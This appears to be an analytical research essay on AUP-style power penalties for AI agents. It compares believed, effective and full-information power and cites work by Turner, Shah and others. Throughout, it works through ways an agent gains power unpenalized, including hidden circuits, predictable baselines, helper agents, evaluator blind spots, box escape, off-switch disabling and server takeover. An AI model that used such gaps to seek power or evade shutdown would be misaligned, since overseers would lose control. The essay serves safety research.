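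This penalty applies only to losses, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent would hold back from gaining power. It does show that the learning rule can matter a lot. The agent raises a stored Q-value when an outcome exceeds it and never lowers one, which works when the same action always has the same result. But at a keypad whose code changes every day, one lucky guess would convince the agent that the code it typed will always work.

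*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the AUP penalty but takes the scores from separate overseers, so the penalty no longer targets the agent's beliefs.

### The case for penalizing believed power

The main argument for penalizing the power an agent believes it has is that the penalty applies to the same estimate that motivates the agent to seek power. An agent chooses plans by what it expects them to achieve. If it takes over a server farm because it expects more computing power to bring more reward, then by its own estimate it can achieve more with the servers than without them. A penalty on believed power measures that difference.

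In the three-square example, the penalty is proportional to what the agent gains by disabling the switch. When the agent thinks shutdown is 95% likely, the gain is 0.95 and the penalty is 1.9. When it thinks shutdown is 0.1% likely, the gain is 0.001 and the penalty is 0.002. The penalty is twice the gain at any probability, whether or not the agent is right about the person.

An agent can't act for the sake of a gain it doesn't foresee. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized Turner's proposal for a newsletter, agreed with focusing on the gains an agent intends. He thought the aim should mainly be to stop AI systems from causing catastrophes intentionally, rather than to guarantee that they never make accidental mistakes. This fits well with the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which attributes most catastrophes to agents that seek power for a purpose.

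According to Shah's summary, penalizing believed power also has a practical advantage, because the agent only has to reason about its own beliefs. Earlier penalties compared states of the world, so designers had to decide which features counted, make sure that the agent's internal categories matched theirs, and decide how far to trace an action's knock-on effects. In Turner's example, an agent jumbles up stars nobody can ever reach. This changes the state of the universe enormously but doesn't change what the agent can do, so the agent receives no penalty. Heitzig and Potham consider this reliance on the agent's perspective a drawback, because the penalty doesn't measure changes in what people are able to do.

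Finally, the penalty is meant to apply only to gains in power that the agent expects, as Turner explained when a reader asked what would happen if an agent came into power unexpectedly. An agent that does an ordinary job and then gains power in a way nobody could have predicted is therefore not penalized for something it could not avoid.

The argument about motives depends on the same beliefs producing both the plan and the penalty. That wasn't the case in SafeLife, where the penalty came from a frozen network while the policy kept learning for millions of steps. Such a policy can learn that a move brings an advantage the frozen network doesn't capture, which gives it an incentive to make the move without a penalty to counter it. An agent that uses one world model for both, as in the 2018 version, doesn't have this problem.

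Turner has also since rejected the assumption that an agent wants the reward it trains on. On Turner's later view, reward works more like a setting for how strongly each experience changes the network, and what the trained agent wants is a separate question. If so, a penalty during training discourages moves that the estimator rates as power gains, but the trained agent may still seek power in ways the estimator never rated. Shah later objected that even if an agent does plan to maximize its reward, its believed power should never rise, because a good planner has already counted the gains it could make.

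### Two errors at the keypad

The mistakes are easy to quantify in the keypad example, where an open door is worth 1 to the agent and a closed door 0.2. In its simplest form, the penalty is the rise in believed power compared with doing nothing, before multiplying by λ.

Suppose a visitor offers the agent a card with a code on it, and the agent can take it now or not at all. Without the card, the agent has no information about the code, and its believed power is 0.208. It thinks such cards are right 90% of the time, so the card would raise its believed power to 0.92. The penalty for taking the card is therefore 0.712.

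If cards like this are right nine times in ten, the agent's effective power also rises by 0.712 on average, and the penalty is accurate. But if the digits on the card are random, the card is right one time in a hundred, like any guess, and the agent's effective power is 0.208 with or without it. The agent is still penalized for a gain of 0.712 that it did not get. With λ = 0.67, it would turn down any job that involved taking the card and was worth less than about 0.48.

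Whether this is a fault depends on why the agent takes the card. If it wants to get into the room, it is trying to gain power, and a penalty that ignored failed attempts would not discourage another attempt, when the card might work. If its job is to carry the card to the front desk, the penalty only hurts the people who want the card delivered.

The opposite error is more worrying. Suppose somebody else has already used up the keypad's one try, so the agent values its position at 0.2. Its job includes switching off a fan in the corridor. The agent doesn't know that the fan and the lock share a circuit, and that switching off the fan opens the door around the corner. Full-information power rises from 0.2 to 1. The agent's effective power also rises if its usual rounds take it past the door. But the agent predicts 0.2 whether or not it switches off the fan, so it receives no penalty.

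Looking further ahead doesn't help an agent whose model lacks the shared circuit. It can simulate a thousand steps, and the door will be closed in all of them. Looking further ahead worked for the off-switch in the 2019 experiments because the agent's model included the switch.

Turner listed as an open question whether inaccurate models would allow large impacts in practice, but thought it unlikely as long as the agent doesn't start near the means of great impact, because an agent with a terrible model couldn't do much. That seems right for an agent that is confused about everything, but the agent in the corridor is wrong about only one wire. Its model is good enough for it to do its job and to use the room once it finds the door open.

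### When the agent finds the open door

On its next round the agent sees the open door, and its believed power rises from 0.2 to 1. The stepwise comparison doesn't penalize this gain. Whether the agent now acts or does nothing, it starts with the door open and knows it, so its believed power is 1 either way and the difference is 0. Walking into the room isn't penalized either, because the agent could just as well wait a moment and walk in afterwards.

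The running total that Turner included in the 2018 version doesn't change this. It carries past penalties forward so that an agent can't forget them, but each penalty keeps the value the agent calculated at the time, which was 0 for the fan.

The result is different if the agent compares its position with a world in which it had never acted. In that world the fan is still running, the door is closed and its attainable utility is 0.2. When it discovers the open door, it pays 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the full value of the gain:

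| | Real gain in full-information power | Stepwise comparison | Comparison with never having acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off the fan | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Seeing the open door | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

This still depends on what the agent believes, because the agent has to work out what would have happened without it. If it assumes that a guard left the door open, then it concludes that the door would have been open anyway, and its penalty is zero. If it thinks the guard and the fan are equally likely causes, it values the world without itself at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and its penalty is 0.4.

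The agent would also be penalized at every step while the door stays open, which gives it a reason to close the door. The designers would want that here, but the same comparison made the agent put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, and the formula does not distinguish the two cases. With the stepwise comparison, the agent leaves the vase off the belt but also keeps its access to the room.

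One reader of Turner's proposal worried about a similar case, in which an agent stumbles on a way to persuade people of anything. Letting it go on running could be dangerous, the reader thought, even if it had never sought the ability. Turner replied that the harm comes from a change in who holds power, and that an agent which already holds a lot without having caused a catastrophe is not much of a threat. But in the corridor, who holds power has changed. The people who locked the room no longer control who enters it, and the agent can now use the room for any plan without penalty.

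## Why a well-informed agent does not expect to gain power

The agent in the corridor gained power because it found a door open that it had expected to be closed. Rohin Shah objects that a well-informed agent can gain believed power only through such surprises. If power is the value of the best plan under the agent's beliefs, and the agent is already following that plan, it has already counted every gain the plan will bring.

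*Reframing Impact* (Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2019) defined an event's impact on someone as the change it makes in their ability to get what they want. Shah pointed out that such a change requires a change in beliefs. An optimal agent in a world without chance events knows exactly how its plan will go, so nothing that happens along the way has any impact on it. Shah granted that nobody will ever build a perfectly optimal agent, but designers want a power penalty most for very capable agents, which come closest to this case.

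### Why the gains cancel out

The argument relies partly on conservation of expected evidence, the rule that an agent can't expect its beliefs to shift in a known direction. Suppose the agent at the keypad is 90% sure of a code and is about to test it. Its confidence will rise to 1 with probability 0.9 and fall to 0 with probability 0.1, so its average confidence after the test is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the same as before. If the average were higher, the agent should raise its estimate before the test.

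This rule isn't enough by itself. Better information lets an agent choose better plans, so by Jensen's inequality its power rises on average when it gets information it hadn't planned on. The Bellman equation, the standard equation for believed power, already counts information that the agent expects to receive. When the agent takes its best action, V̂(*b*) is the expected reward now plus γ times the expected V̂(*b*′), and rearranging gives

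expected V̂(*b*′) = (V̂(*b*) − expected reward now)/γ

With no discounting (γ = 1), the expected V̂(*b*′) equals V̂(*b*) at every step of the plan that earns no reward. When a step earns a reward, the expected V̂(*b*′) is lower than V̂(*b*) by that amount.

If the agent takes some other action, the left side is the same or smaller, because V̂(*b*) is the value of the best action. So for any goal and any action, the agent can expect to keep its ability or lose some of it, but not to gain any. This also holds on average over goals.

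These are all the agent's own expectations, so even a badly informed agent satisfies the equation if it reasons consistently. If its beliefs are also calibrated, its actual gains and losses of power cancel on average.

With γ below 1, dividing by γ makes a plan's value rise slowly and steadily. At γ = 0.99, a plan whose reward arrives in 100 steps starts at 37% of its final value and gains about 1% per step. A plan to seize a data centre and a plan to repot a plant gain value at the same rate, so this rise does not measure power.

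### A note within reach

Suppose somebody has written the code on a note beside the keypad, and the note will stay there. The agent knows that the note is there and that it is accurate, but hasn't read it yet. It gives each of the 100 codes a probability of 1%, exactly like the clueless agent. But its best plan is "read the note, then type what it says", which is certain to open the door, so its believed power is already 1. It is still 1 after the agent reads the note, and still 1 when the door opens. (Discounting would add the small rise per step.)

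If the agent thinks there is only a 5% chance of a note, and can look without giving anything up, its believed power is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.208 = 0.2476. Finding a note raises this by 0.7524, and finding none lowers it by 0.0396. The gain and the loss are both 0.0376 when weighted by their probabilities, so they cancel.

Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, raised the same puzzle after Turner's 2020 talk on power. An agent in a box seems to gain power by getting out, but Miles asked whether it already has that power once it has thought of a good plan for getting out. Turner called this the big issue with defining power by optimal value. An agent with consistent beliefs about the future doesn't expect its power to grow, even if it is trying to maximize that power. Its estimate of its power changes only when something surprises it, such as somebody letting it out of a box it thought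 was too hard to escape.

A real agent with limited time to think also has its estimate of its own power jump when it comes up with the escape plan. It has only been thinking at that point, so a penalty on actions misses the jump. If the agent already has the plan when it acts, escaping does not raise the estimate further.

Full-information power follows the same rule. In the corridor, switching off the fan opens the door. A fully informed agent would know about the shared circuit and could switch off the fan whenever it liked, so its power is, strictly, 1 both before and after. Comparing a fan that runs forever with a fan that is off gives a gain of 0.8, but this ignores the agent's ability to switch it off. The real agent's effective power does rise, because it would never have thought of using the fan to open the door.

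### Acting compared with waiting

Miles's puzzle compares an agent's power at two moments. Most versions of the penalty instead compare two options at the same moment, acting and doing nothing. The results differ when an opportunity is about to disappear. Suppose a guard will collect the note in one minute:

| What happens to the note | Power before | Power after reading it | Power after waiting a minute | Change over time from reading | Reading compared with waiting |
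|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The guard takes it | 1 | 1 | 0.208 | 0 | 0.792 |

The objection applies fully to a penalty that compares the agent's position with its starting state, because that penalty measures change over time. This probably explains why that version let the agent disable its off-switch in the 2019 grid worlds. The agent was able to disable the switch from the start, so its initial attainable utility already included staying on. Being shut down would have changed that utility, so the penalty discouraged it.

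Comparing an action with waiting still gives a well-informed agent a penalty, but only if the agent would lose an opportunity by waiting. A one-step comparison counts only losses within one step, while a longer one also counts later losses, as in the off-switch example, where people shut the agent down after two steps. Turner suggested waiting as long as a week, and thought that the penalty would then apply in all the classic catastrophe stories if the auxiliary goal was survival. But it applies only in those where people would take the opportunity away during that week.

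An opportunity that stays open never shows up as a gain in power. If a server has a security flaw that nobody is going to fix, the agent can take over the server today or next month, and by this measure doing it today gains only a month's head start. Comparing the agent's position with a world in which it never acted doesn't change this, because the flaw exists in that world too, and the formula assumes that the agent would use it from then on.

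A commenter on one of Turner's posts described the penalty's purpose as stopping an agent from turning potential power into actual power. The value of the best plan measures only potential power.

### Auxiliary goals as a proxy

Shah thought that AUP's safety in practice comes partly from its use of auxiliary goals. An agent that follows the best plan for its task is usually not following the best plan for an auxiliary goal such as stacking crates, so its attainable utility for stacking crates can change as it works, even if its beliefs are perfect. Shah liked this proxy for power and expected it to differ from the ordinary notion only in very weird circumstances or when an agent was searching for ways around it.

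By the inequality above, though, these changes over time can only be downwards on average, apart from discounting. A robot that walks to the mailroom may lose the chance to stack crates in the workshop. It can't expect its crate-stacking ability to improve, because the best plan for stacking crates could already have included that walk. A penalty on gains therefore still needs the comparison with waiting.

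The auxiliary goals help tell gains in power from ordinary progress. Suppose the robot's task is to post a parcel, and the last collection is in one minute, when the guard will also take the note. For the robot's own task, posting the parcel is much better than waiting, but it makes little difference to the other goals. For nearly all of those other goals, reading the note is better than waiting. If the penalty uses only the robot's own task, as in Turner's 2020 version, posting the parcel is penalized even though it is harmless, and reading the note may not be penalized at all.

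Shah made a similar criticism of that version. Without auxiliary goals, the agent's instructions amount to "optimize for R, but don't optimize for long-term R", which Shah found a strange stand-in for avoiding power. Shah would rather use a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough, or a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few percent of the actions that some trusted source might take. Both are simpler and have a similar effect. Another commenter worried that the agent would keep repeating an action with a small immediate reward when a longer, equally harmless plan would earn much more.

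Turner thought there was a 65% chance that the 2020 version was better than auxiliary goals for superhuman agents, but was also sympathetic to the argument that it wasn't quite right.

An agent can game auxiliary goals, for example by building a helper like the one Armstrong imagined. Shah concluded that the proxy was useful but not safe for a superintelligent agent.

### Less informed beliefs as a reference point

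The other source of safety that Shah identified is a comparison with "dumber" beliefs, though he warned that this part of the analysis was fuzzy. The designer could compare the agent's estimate with the one it would have if it were going to do nothing, or act at random, for *N* steps before following its best plan. The agent knows that it won't really spend those steps that way, so this second estimate leaves out something it knows about itself.

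Conservation of expected evidence applies only to a set of beliefs judged by itself, so someone who knows more can often predict which way a less informed estimate will move. Suppose an onlooker who has never heard of the note puts the agent's power at 0.208. The onlooker sees a 1% chance that this estimate will rise by 0.792 and a 99% chance that it will fall by 0.008, and so expects no change on average. But the agent has read the note and knows that the onlooker's estimate will rise to 1 as soon as the agent types the code. A designer who measures power with the onlooker's beliefs can therefore penalize the agent for a rise of 0.792.

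The size of the penalty then depends on the probability *p* that the onlooker assigns to the right code, and nothing about the agent or the door determines which *p* to use. The onlooker sees a rise in power of 0.8 × (1 − *p*), which is 0.792 at *p* = 0.01, 0.4 at *p* = 0.5, and zero if the onlooker knows the code too.

Shah's main concern was that the method doesn't use the AI's understanding of its environment, so its effect would probably vary a lot from one environment to another. The number of steps *N* can cause this problem. If the guard collects the note after ten minutes, a five-minute comparison gives no penalty for reading it and a fifteen-minute comparison gives the full 0.792. But if the robot's battery will run out after twelve minutes, the fifteen-minute comparison also penalizes the robot for plugging itself in, even though its owners may want it to do that.

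Discarding the agent's knowledge can also hide a gain that the agent intends. Suppose the agent in the corridor does know that the fan and the lock share a circuit, but the onlooker doesn't. If the designer uses the onlooker's beliefs to predict the result of each action, switching off the fan looks harmless, and the agent can deliberately open the door without a penalty. If the designer uses the onlooker's beliefs only for the reference point and the agent's own beliefs for the result, doing nothing gets the same penalty as switching off the fan, because in both cases the agent believes that it can get into the room and its power is 0.8 above the onlooker's estimate.

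A reader of Turner's posts suggested comparing actions with a random action instead of with inaction, partly to block the trick with the helper. Turner answered that an agent that could predict the random action could steer into situations where that action was nearly the best one, and so gain a lot of power for a small penalty. Averaging over all possible random actions leaves no single action to predict, but the reader conceded that an agent with many actions could arrange for most of them to have the same effect.

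### Power as people perceive it

Turner replied to Shah that the objection missed the idea behind AUP, which was to penalize gains in power in the intuitive sense. People would still say that an agent gained power by acquiring a fortune, even if the world was secretly deterministic and the agent had foreseen every step.

Shah wasn't persuaded, and asked for an example of something that would change the power of an optimal agent with perfect beliefs. Turner said that intuitive power is about opportunities that are easy to exploit, meaning that an intelligence of about human level could notice and use them. By that standard, gaining a lot of money increases an agent's power, however clever the agent is. Turner later based a definition of power relative to a learning algorithm on the same idea.

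Shah answered that if the standard is how things look to people, the proposal is one of many conceptual solutions to AI alignment, such as "do what I mean", "be nice" and "follow norms". Turner thought that penalizing power had the advantage of not depending on human values. Shah replied that several of the other solutions, such as being obedient, didn't either, but that all of them required the AI to know something about humans, and so did penalizing power as people perceive it.

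Turner's last argument was that the concept simplifies the problem by letting researchers ask whether a reliable penalty on perceived gains in power would be enough, and the answer isn't obvious. Shah replied that the same was true of a reliable reward for actions that people perceive as nice. The only real difference Shah saw was that researchers had more hope of defining power without mentioning humans, but any such definition would run into the original objection. After they continued the discussion in private, Turner clarified that the claim was just that the concept was correct, and that this was only mild evidence that an implementation would work for a superintelligent agent.

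Shah seems right about definitions that rely only on the agent's best plan, but the comparison with niceness is probably too harsh. Researchers can test whether a person of ordinary ability would find the note and open the door, and people would mostly agree on the result, much more than they would on whether opening the door was nice. The test also quantifies the onlooker's ignorance, though it doesn't stop the agent from using things no person would notice.

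Turner also became less hopeful about finding a clean definition of "don't gain power". Turner wrote that, in a sense, the agent always had the power and we only come to realize it. Turner suspected that people use a rule of thumb when they judge that someone else has gained power.

### Settings with several agents

Shah shared that suspicion, and suggested that anyone who still wanted a neat definition might look at settings with several agents. An agent can't be "larger" than an environment that contains others like it, so it can't have perfectly calibrated beliefs about what will happen.

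Turner's original theorems were about a single agent. In a project that Turner mentored, Stavrianos extended his measure to games with multiple agents in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*. The motivation was the idea that most sufficiently advanced agents would fight over resources.

However, having opponents doesn't by itself get around the objection. Suppose the guard now sets the code to keep this particular agent out, and each tries to predict the other. They can't both succeed, because a guard who could predict which code the agent would type would choose a different one. But they can both be calibrated. If the guard draws the code at random and the agent gives each code a 1% chance, both are right about the odds, and the agent's power is 0.208 with no expected gain. Conservation requires the probabilities to be accurate, but it doesn't require certainty. Outside such simple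 games, each agent would have to model something as complicated as itself, so some miscalibration is likely. The agent still wouldn't expect the gains that this miscalibration causes, so it couldn't include them in a penalty that it calculates beforehand.

In settings with several agents, a designer can also measure how one agent's actions affect the others' power. Suppose the agent reads the note, opens the door and changes the code. Its own power is 1 throughout, but the power of the room's owner, who used to know the code, drops from 1 to 0.208. The choice of comparison matters here too. If the agent already plans to change the code, it forecasts that the owner's power tomorrow will be 0.208 even before it touches the keypad. The loss of 0.792 appears if the designer uses the owner's beliefs, or compares the agent's plan with one in which it never changes the code.

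## Penalizing the power the agent actually has

A penalty on believed power did not count the open door in the corridor because the agent's model left out the circuit that the fan and the lock share. An obvious remedy is to penalize the power the agent actually gains. Whether that changes the agent's behavior depends on who calculates the penalty and whether they do so before or after the agent acts.

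### Planning with the agent's own beliefs

Suppose the designers define the penalty by effective power, and the agent picks its actions by planning ahead. To compare its options, it has to predict the penalty each one will bring, but it doesn't know which state the world is in. So it takes every state *s* that it considers possible, works out what its plan π̂ would achieve there, and averages the results using its own probabilities *q*(*s*):

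sum over *s* of *q*(*s*) × (value of π̂ in state *s*)

The same sum gives the agent's believed power. The two penalties are therefore equal for every action, so the agent behaves the same under either. This holds even if its beliefs are poorly calibrated, because it predicts both from the same beliefs.

Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves a general version. The agent assigns weights to a set of possible environments, each of which may respond to everything that has happened so far. The value of a fixed plan under this mixture is the weighted average of its values in each environment. Hutter also distinguishes the reward the agent expects, the reward it actually gets, and the reward an agent that knew the true environment would get. For a single goal, these are believed, effective and full-information power, respectively.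 *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the same rule for an agent partway through its task, with weights updated on what it has seen, so the equality also holds for the later steps of a plan.

The new definition therefore changes nothing in the cases that motivated it. An agent that thinks visitors' cards are right 90% of the time still expects a rise of 0.712 from taking one, even if the digits on it are random. The agent in the corridor still expects no rise from switching off the fan.

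The equality holds if the penalty compares averages, as the AUP formulas do, but it can fail if the penalty is calculated separately for each state. Suppose a lever switches a door between open and closed. The agent can't see the door, which is equally likely to be open or closed, and it can pull the lever now or not at all. Its believed power is 0.6 whether or not it pulls, so a penalty on the average rise is 0. But in half of the possible states, pulling the lever raises its effective power by 0.8. A penalty on rises alone, calculated state by state and then averaged, would be 0.4.

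Full-information power gives a different result even when the penalty compares averages. The agent now has to imagine the best plan for each state, not the one plan it would really follow, and average the values of those:

sum over *s* of *q*(*s*) × (best value in state *s*)

Hauskrecht used this approximation as an upper limit. At the keypad, each of the 100 possible states has a code that opens the door, so an agent with no clue scores 1 on this measure. Its believed power and its forecast of its effective power are both 0.208. The difference between 1 and 0.208 is the value of perfect information.

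Even so, the 1 comes from the agent's beliefs, so an agent that doesn't know the wiring has been cut still forecasts a 1. The corridor agent's forecast for the fan is zero under this target too, because no state in its model includes the shared circuit.

### What training can add

In training, the penalty can come after the action. Designers often train agents in simulators whose full state they can read. Once the agent has switched off the fan, the simulator can calculate how much more the agent would now achieve on each auxiliary goal and subtract that increase from its reward. This works even if the agent doesn't know why its reward fell.

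Suppose switching off the fan gives a reward of 0.3, and the agent's rounds take it past the door, so its effective power actually rises by 0.8. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is 0.536 and the total is −0.236. An agent that plans with a model lacking the circuit expects 0.3 every time, so it keeps switching off the fan. An agent that learns the value of each action from the rewards it receives learns −0.236 for switching off the fan and 0 for leaving it alone, so it stops.

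The agent learns from the average reward, though. If a fraction *f* of the training buildings have the shared circuit and nothing distinguishes them, the average reward for switching off the fan is 0.3 − 0.536*f*, which is negative only if *f* is above 56%. If one building in ten has the circuit, the agent earns 0.246 on average, keeps switching off fans, and gets into the room one time in ten. If a yellow cable by the fan marks those buildings, the agent can learn to leave the fan alone wherever it sees one. A calibrated planner that knew the same frequencies would make the same choices, so training here has roughly the same effect as better beliefs.

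An agent trained in a building where the lock shares a circuit with a fan may not generalize to one where the lock shares a circuit with a lamp. The agent also has to open the door during training to learn not to open it. This is a poor way to teach an agent not to take over a data center, unless the data center is simulated. A simulator has only the circuits its builders put there, so the agent can't learn from it about circuits they missed.

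Published experiments haven't tested any of this. The agents' estimates in the 2019 grid worlds were too accurate for the three kinds of power to differ much. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues evaluated agents on the environments they had trained in, so their results don't show what the penalty does in unfamiliar ones.

The 2019 paper suggests a way to carry a penalty over to a new job. The designer trains an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keeps the Q-functions it learned for each. An agent with a more ambitious task is then penalized for actions that change how well it could do those three jobs, such as making a mess or interfering with the equipment. Turner and colleagues speculate that a few goals related to the task would be enough to make an agent conservative when it can't see the whole state. That seems plausible for messes and vases, which the agent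 has dealt with before. For a new way of gaining power, the old Q-functions' estimates would be guesses.

### Full-information power as a target

Suppose an agent has to deliver a parcel to a desk beside the keypad, and the corridor leading there locks in one minute. The agent knows nothing about the code. If it waits, it is shut out and its power is 0.2. If it goes, its effective power is 0.208 on average and its full-information power is 1. With λ = 0.67, the penalty for going is about 0.005 on effective power and 0.536 on full-information power. A penalty on full-information power would therefore make the agent turn down any delivery worth less than 0.536, although it would get into the room only once in a hundred tries.

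People who write planning software are used to this kind of overestimate. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a guessing game. The world is in one of two states with equal probability. The agent can either wait or guess the state, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess. It learns nothing by waiting, and each time it waits the state switches with probability 0.2. Its best option is to guess immediately, for an expected reward of 0.5.

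If a planner assumes that the agent will be able to see the state from the next step on, waiting looks better than guessing, with an apparent value of γ, which is at least 0.9 in the example. An agent that relied on this value would wait forever, because its beliefs never change and so the comparison is the same at every step.

A power penalty would contain the same error. If the game is an auxiliary goal and γ = 0.95, guessing is really worth 0.025 more than waiting a step and then guessing (0.5 against 0.475). Under the full-information assumption, it seems to be worth 0.45 less. An AUP penalty for guessing based on this assumption would be 18 times too large and would treat a small gain as a large loss.

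Krale and colleagues get a closer estimate by assuming that the agent sees the state late. With a one-step delay, waiting seems to be worth 0.8γ, which is 0.76 at γ = 0.95. With a two-step delay, it seems to be worth 0.68γ², or 0.61 at the same γ. A designer could use these values as targets between full-information and effective power, but longer delays take much more computation.

In the parcel example, full-information power looks sensitive to the agent's location because the locked corridor is the only way in. In a world with people, phones and networks, an agent that knew everything would have other routes. It would know what to say to the guard, or which password the building manager uses.

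Turner made a similar point in 2020 about AI boxing, which means confining an AI to a computer with very little outside contact. Turner concluded that a box barely reduces what a superintelligent agent could achieve if it acted nearly optimally, and asked whether anything short of shutting the agent off changes its optimal power much.

If not, a penalty on full-information power has almost nothing to measure. Taking over a data center might raise an agent's power from 0.990 to 0.995, and no estimate of either number would be accurate enough to show the difference. Raising λ to make such small changes count would also multiply the estimation errors.

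Turner was more worried about small gains in power near the top of the scale than about larger gains lower down. An agent might raise its power from 0.5 to 0.9 by becoming more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but going from 0.9 to 0.99 probably means taking power away from people. A penalty proportional to the increase would be 0.4λ for the first change and only 0.09λ for the second. This was part of the reason for rescaling the penalty by how much the agent would lose by waiting.

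The choice between effective and full-information power matters less when the agent can recover from its mistakes. Hutter proves that if any single plan does as well as possible in the long run, on average per step, in every environment the agent considers, then the agent's own best plan does too. Such a plan exists if the agent has unlimited tries at the keypad, because it can go through all 100 codes. Its effective power is then lower than its full-information power only because finding the code takes time. If the agent has one try, no single plan opens the door in all 100 cases, and the gap remains. The theorem also assumes that the true environment is among those the agent considers, which isn't so for the agent in the corridor.

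### Effective power and the evaluator

Effective power comes closest to what people worry about. An agent isn't dangerous just because it wrongly believes it can open the safe, or because it could open it by extraordinary luck. But the agent can't measure its own effective power, so someone else has to.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, make the same three-way distinction for empowerment. "Subjective" empowerment uses the agent's beliefs about what its actions do, "objective" empowerment uses the true probabilities, and "true" empowerment is what the agent can actually do. They say one would ideally want true empowerment, but they have no operational definition of it. Researchers usually don't know the true probabilities in large environments either, so the paper uses the subjective version.

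The objective version doesn't quite assume full information. In the paper's test, an agent in a maze can go left or right, where one side has cheese and the other a shock, or go to a cue that shows where the cheese is. Wilson and colleagues give the agent the true probabilities, so subjective and objective empowerment agree, and both start at 1 bit. An agent that also knew where the cheese was would have three distinguishable results to choose from, so its empowerment would be log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

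They see two things that keep an agent from using all the influence open to it: false beliefs and its own preferences. They illustrate the second with a footballer, who can send the ball almost anywhere but has only one sensible choice in front of an open goal. Likewise, an agent in the maze that loves cheese always does the same thing, so an evaluator who measured influence from its actual choices would get 0 bits.

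Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) come closer to a working measure in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, using transcripts of what agents did. For each step, they estimate how much an observer could learn from the agent's action about the state some steps later, then average over the states the agent visits. They call the result effective empowerment, and it uses the choices the agent actually makes, whereas ordinary empowerment uses the most informative choices possible. They vary the agent's goals to get a range of behavior.

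In text, the same state can be worded in many ways, so counting states fails. Song and colleagues train neural networks to match later observations with earlier actions, and calculate the estimate from the networks' scores. They checked it in two small games, moving around a five-by-five grid and the Tower of Hanoi, where they could calculate the true values. An agent shut in by fixed boxes scored lowest and one that could push the boxes aside scored highest, as expected. Across states, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values.

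That is good enough to compare situations, but a penalty subtracts the size of the estimates, and rank correlation measures only whether they come in the right order. The method also has a bias that disappears only with unlimited training data. Because it ignores which goal the agent was pursuing, an agent that always presses the wrong one of the two lamp buttons would still score a full bit.

An evaluator can measure the agent's effective power at the keypad without knowing the code. If the evaluator saw the agent watch the guard set the code, effective power is 1, whatever the code is. If the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent was watching, and assumes it would guess otherwise, the estimate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.208 = 0.604.

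The 0.604 is also a belief, and the target is "objective" only in the sense that the beliefs belong to someone other than the agent. This can still be an improvement, because the evaluator may not share the agent's blind spots. The building's electrician, for example, would have known about the fan. But if designers train the agent against the evaluator's estimates, the power gains that remain after training will tend to be the ones the evaluator overlooks.

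*SysAdmin* (2026), a benchmark by Propensity Labs, gives some idea of evaluator error. It has leading language models work as system administrators on a realistic Linux machine and tests for power-seeking behavior, such as acquiring resources or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. The researchers detected power-seeking every time they explicitly told models to seek power. In ordinary use, they had to correct their estimates for bias using human-labelled examples, and the corrected rates of power-seeking were between 0 and about 5% per model.

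A correction like this works on averages. Suppose a judge flags 8% of sessions, catches every real case, and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones. The true rate is (0.08 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or about 3%. That estimate is fine for a benchmark, but a penalty applies to individual actions. If each flag reduced the agent's reward, more than half of the penalties would fall on innocent sessions, and the designers couldn't identify those sessions from the average error.

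### Does power depend on how we model the world?

Measuring effective or full-information power requires a list of possible states, and critics of POWER argued that the result depends on how someone draws up that list. Turner and colleagues had themselves criticized empowerment in 2019 as too sensitive to how a designer encodes the agent's actions.

In one critic's example, a student writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog's contents are part of the state, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, every state has the same number of options ahead of it, and POWER is the same everywhere. In another example, Pac-Man can either run into a ghost and lose or keep playing. Most goals seem to favor staying alive, because it leaves more options, but most would favor dying if the "game over" state were really five googolplex (a number too long to write out) different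 states that look alike to us.

Turner at first granted some dependence on modelling choices and recommended checking that conclusions hold across the plausible ones. Turner later conceded less, arguing that once designers have built an agent, its sensors determine which states it can tell apart, its controls determine which actions it has, and the environment determines what follows from each action. So the claim about five googolplex states is a claim about the agent's input. Anyone can check it, and for Pac-Man it is false.

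Suppose a patient agent must type a code into a keypad, and each final state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. If the agent's camera shows only the door, there are two outcomes, open and closed, and the POWER of standing at the keypad is 2/3. If the camera also shows the digits on the display, the 99 wrong codes lead to 99 different pictures of a closed door. POWER rises to 100/101, or about 0.99, and for 99 out of 100 random goals the best choice is a wrong code. On Turner's view, this difference in POWER isn't arbitrary, because it is a fact about the camera.

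One commenter replied that the subjectivity had only moved to the choice of architecture. Turner claimed only that predictions about a given agent don't depend on personal judgment, not that one architecture was correct.

The critic with the blog raised a harder case, in which a state records the position of every atom. Different actions would then almost always lead to different states, so POWER would again be equal everywhere, even if the agent could take over most of the world's computers. Turner agreed that if goals can refer to the full record of an agent's actions, most of them don't favor gaining power. But the goals people would give an agent have much more structure, and Turner expected power-seeking to show up again for those. The critic had also said that POWER needs a well-chosen set of goals, so their views were closer than their long argument suggests.

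More recent work gives the critics some support. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that one can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference, which includes a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. There are usually several sensible boundaries. For an agent that runs on a neural network, the boundary could go around the whole network or only its last few layers, and earlier work they cite shows that even the optimal policy can depend on the choice. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of a frame to later research.

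The boundary between agent and world also determines what counts as doing nothing under a power penalty. Suppose an agent has set up a script that rents another server every hour. If the script is part of the world, the next server arrives whether or not the agent acts, so there is no penalty. If the script is part of the agent, doing nothing includes stopping the script, so the next server counts as a gain in power. Turner's reply seems right about an agent that already exists, but it doesn't settle where to draw the boundary, because the penalty's designers choose the boundary as well as the goals.

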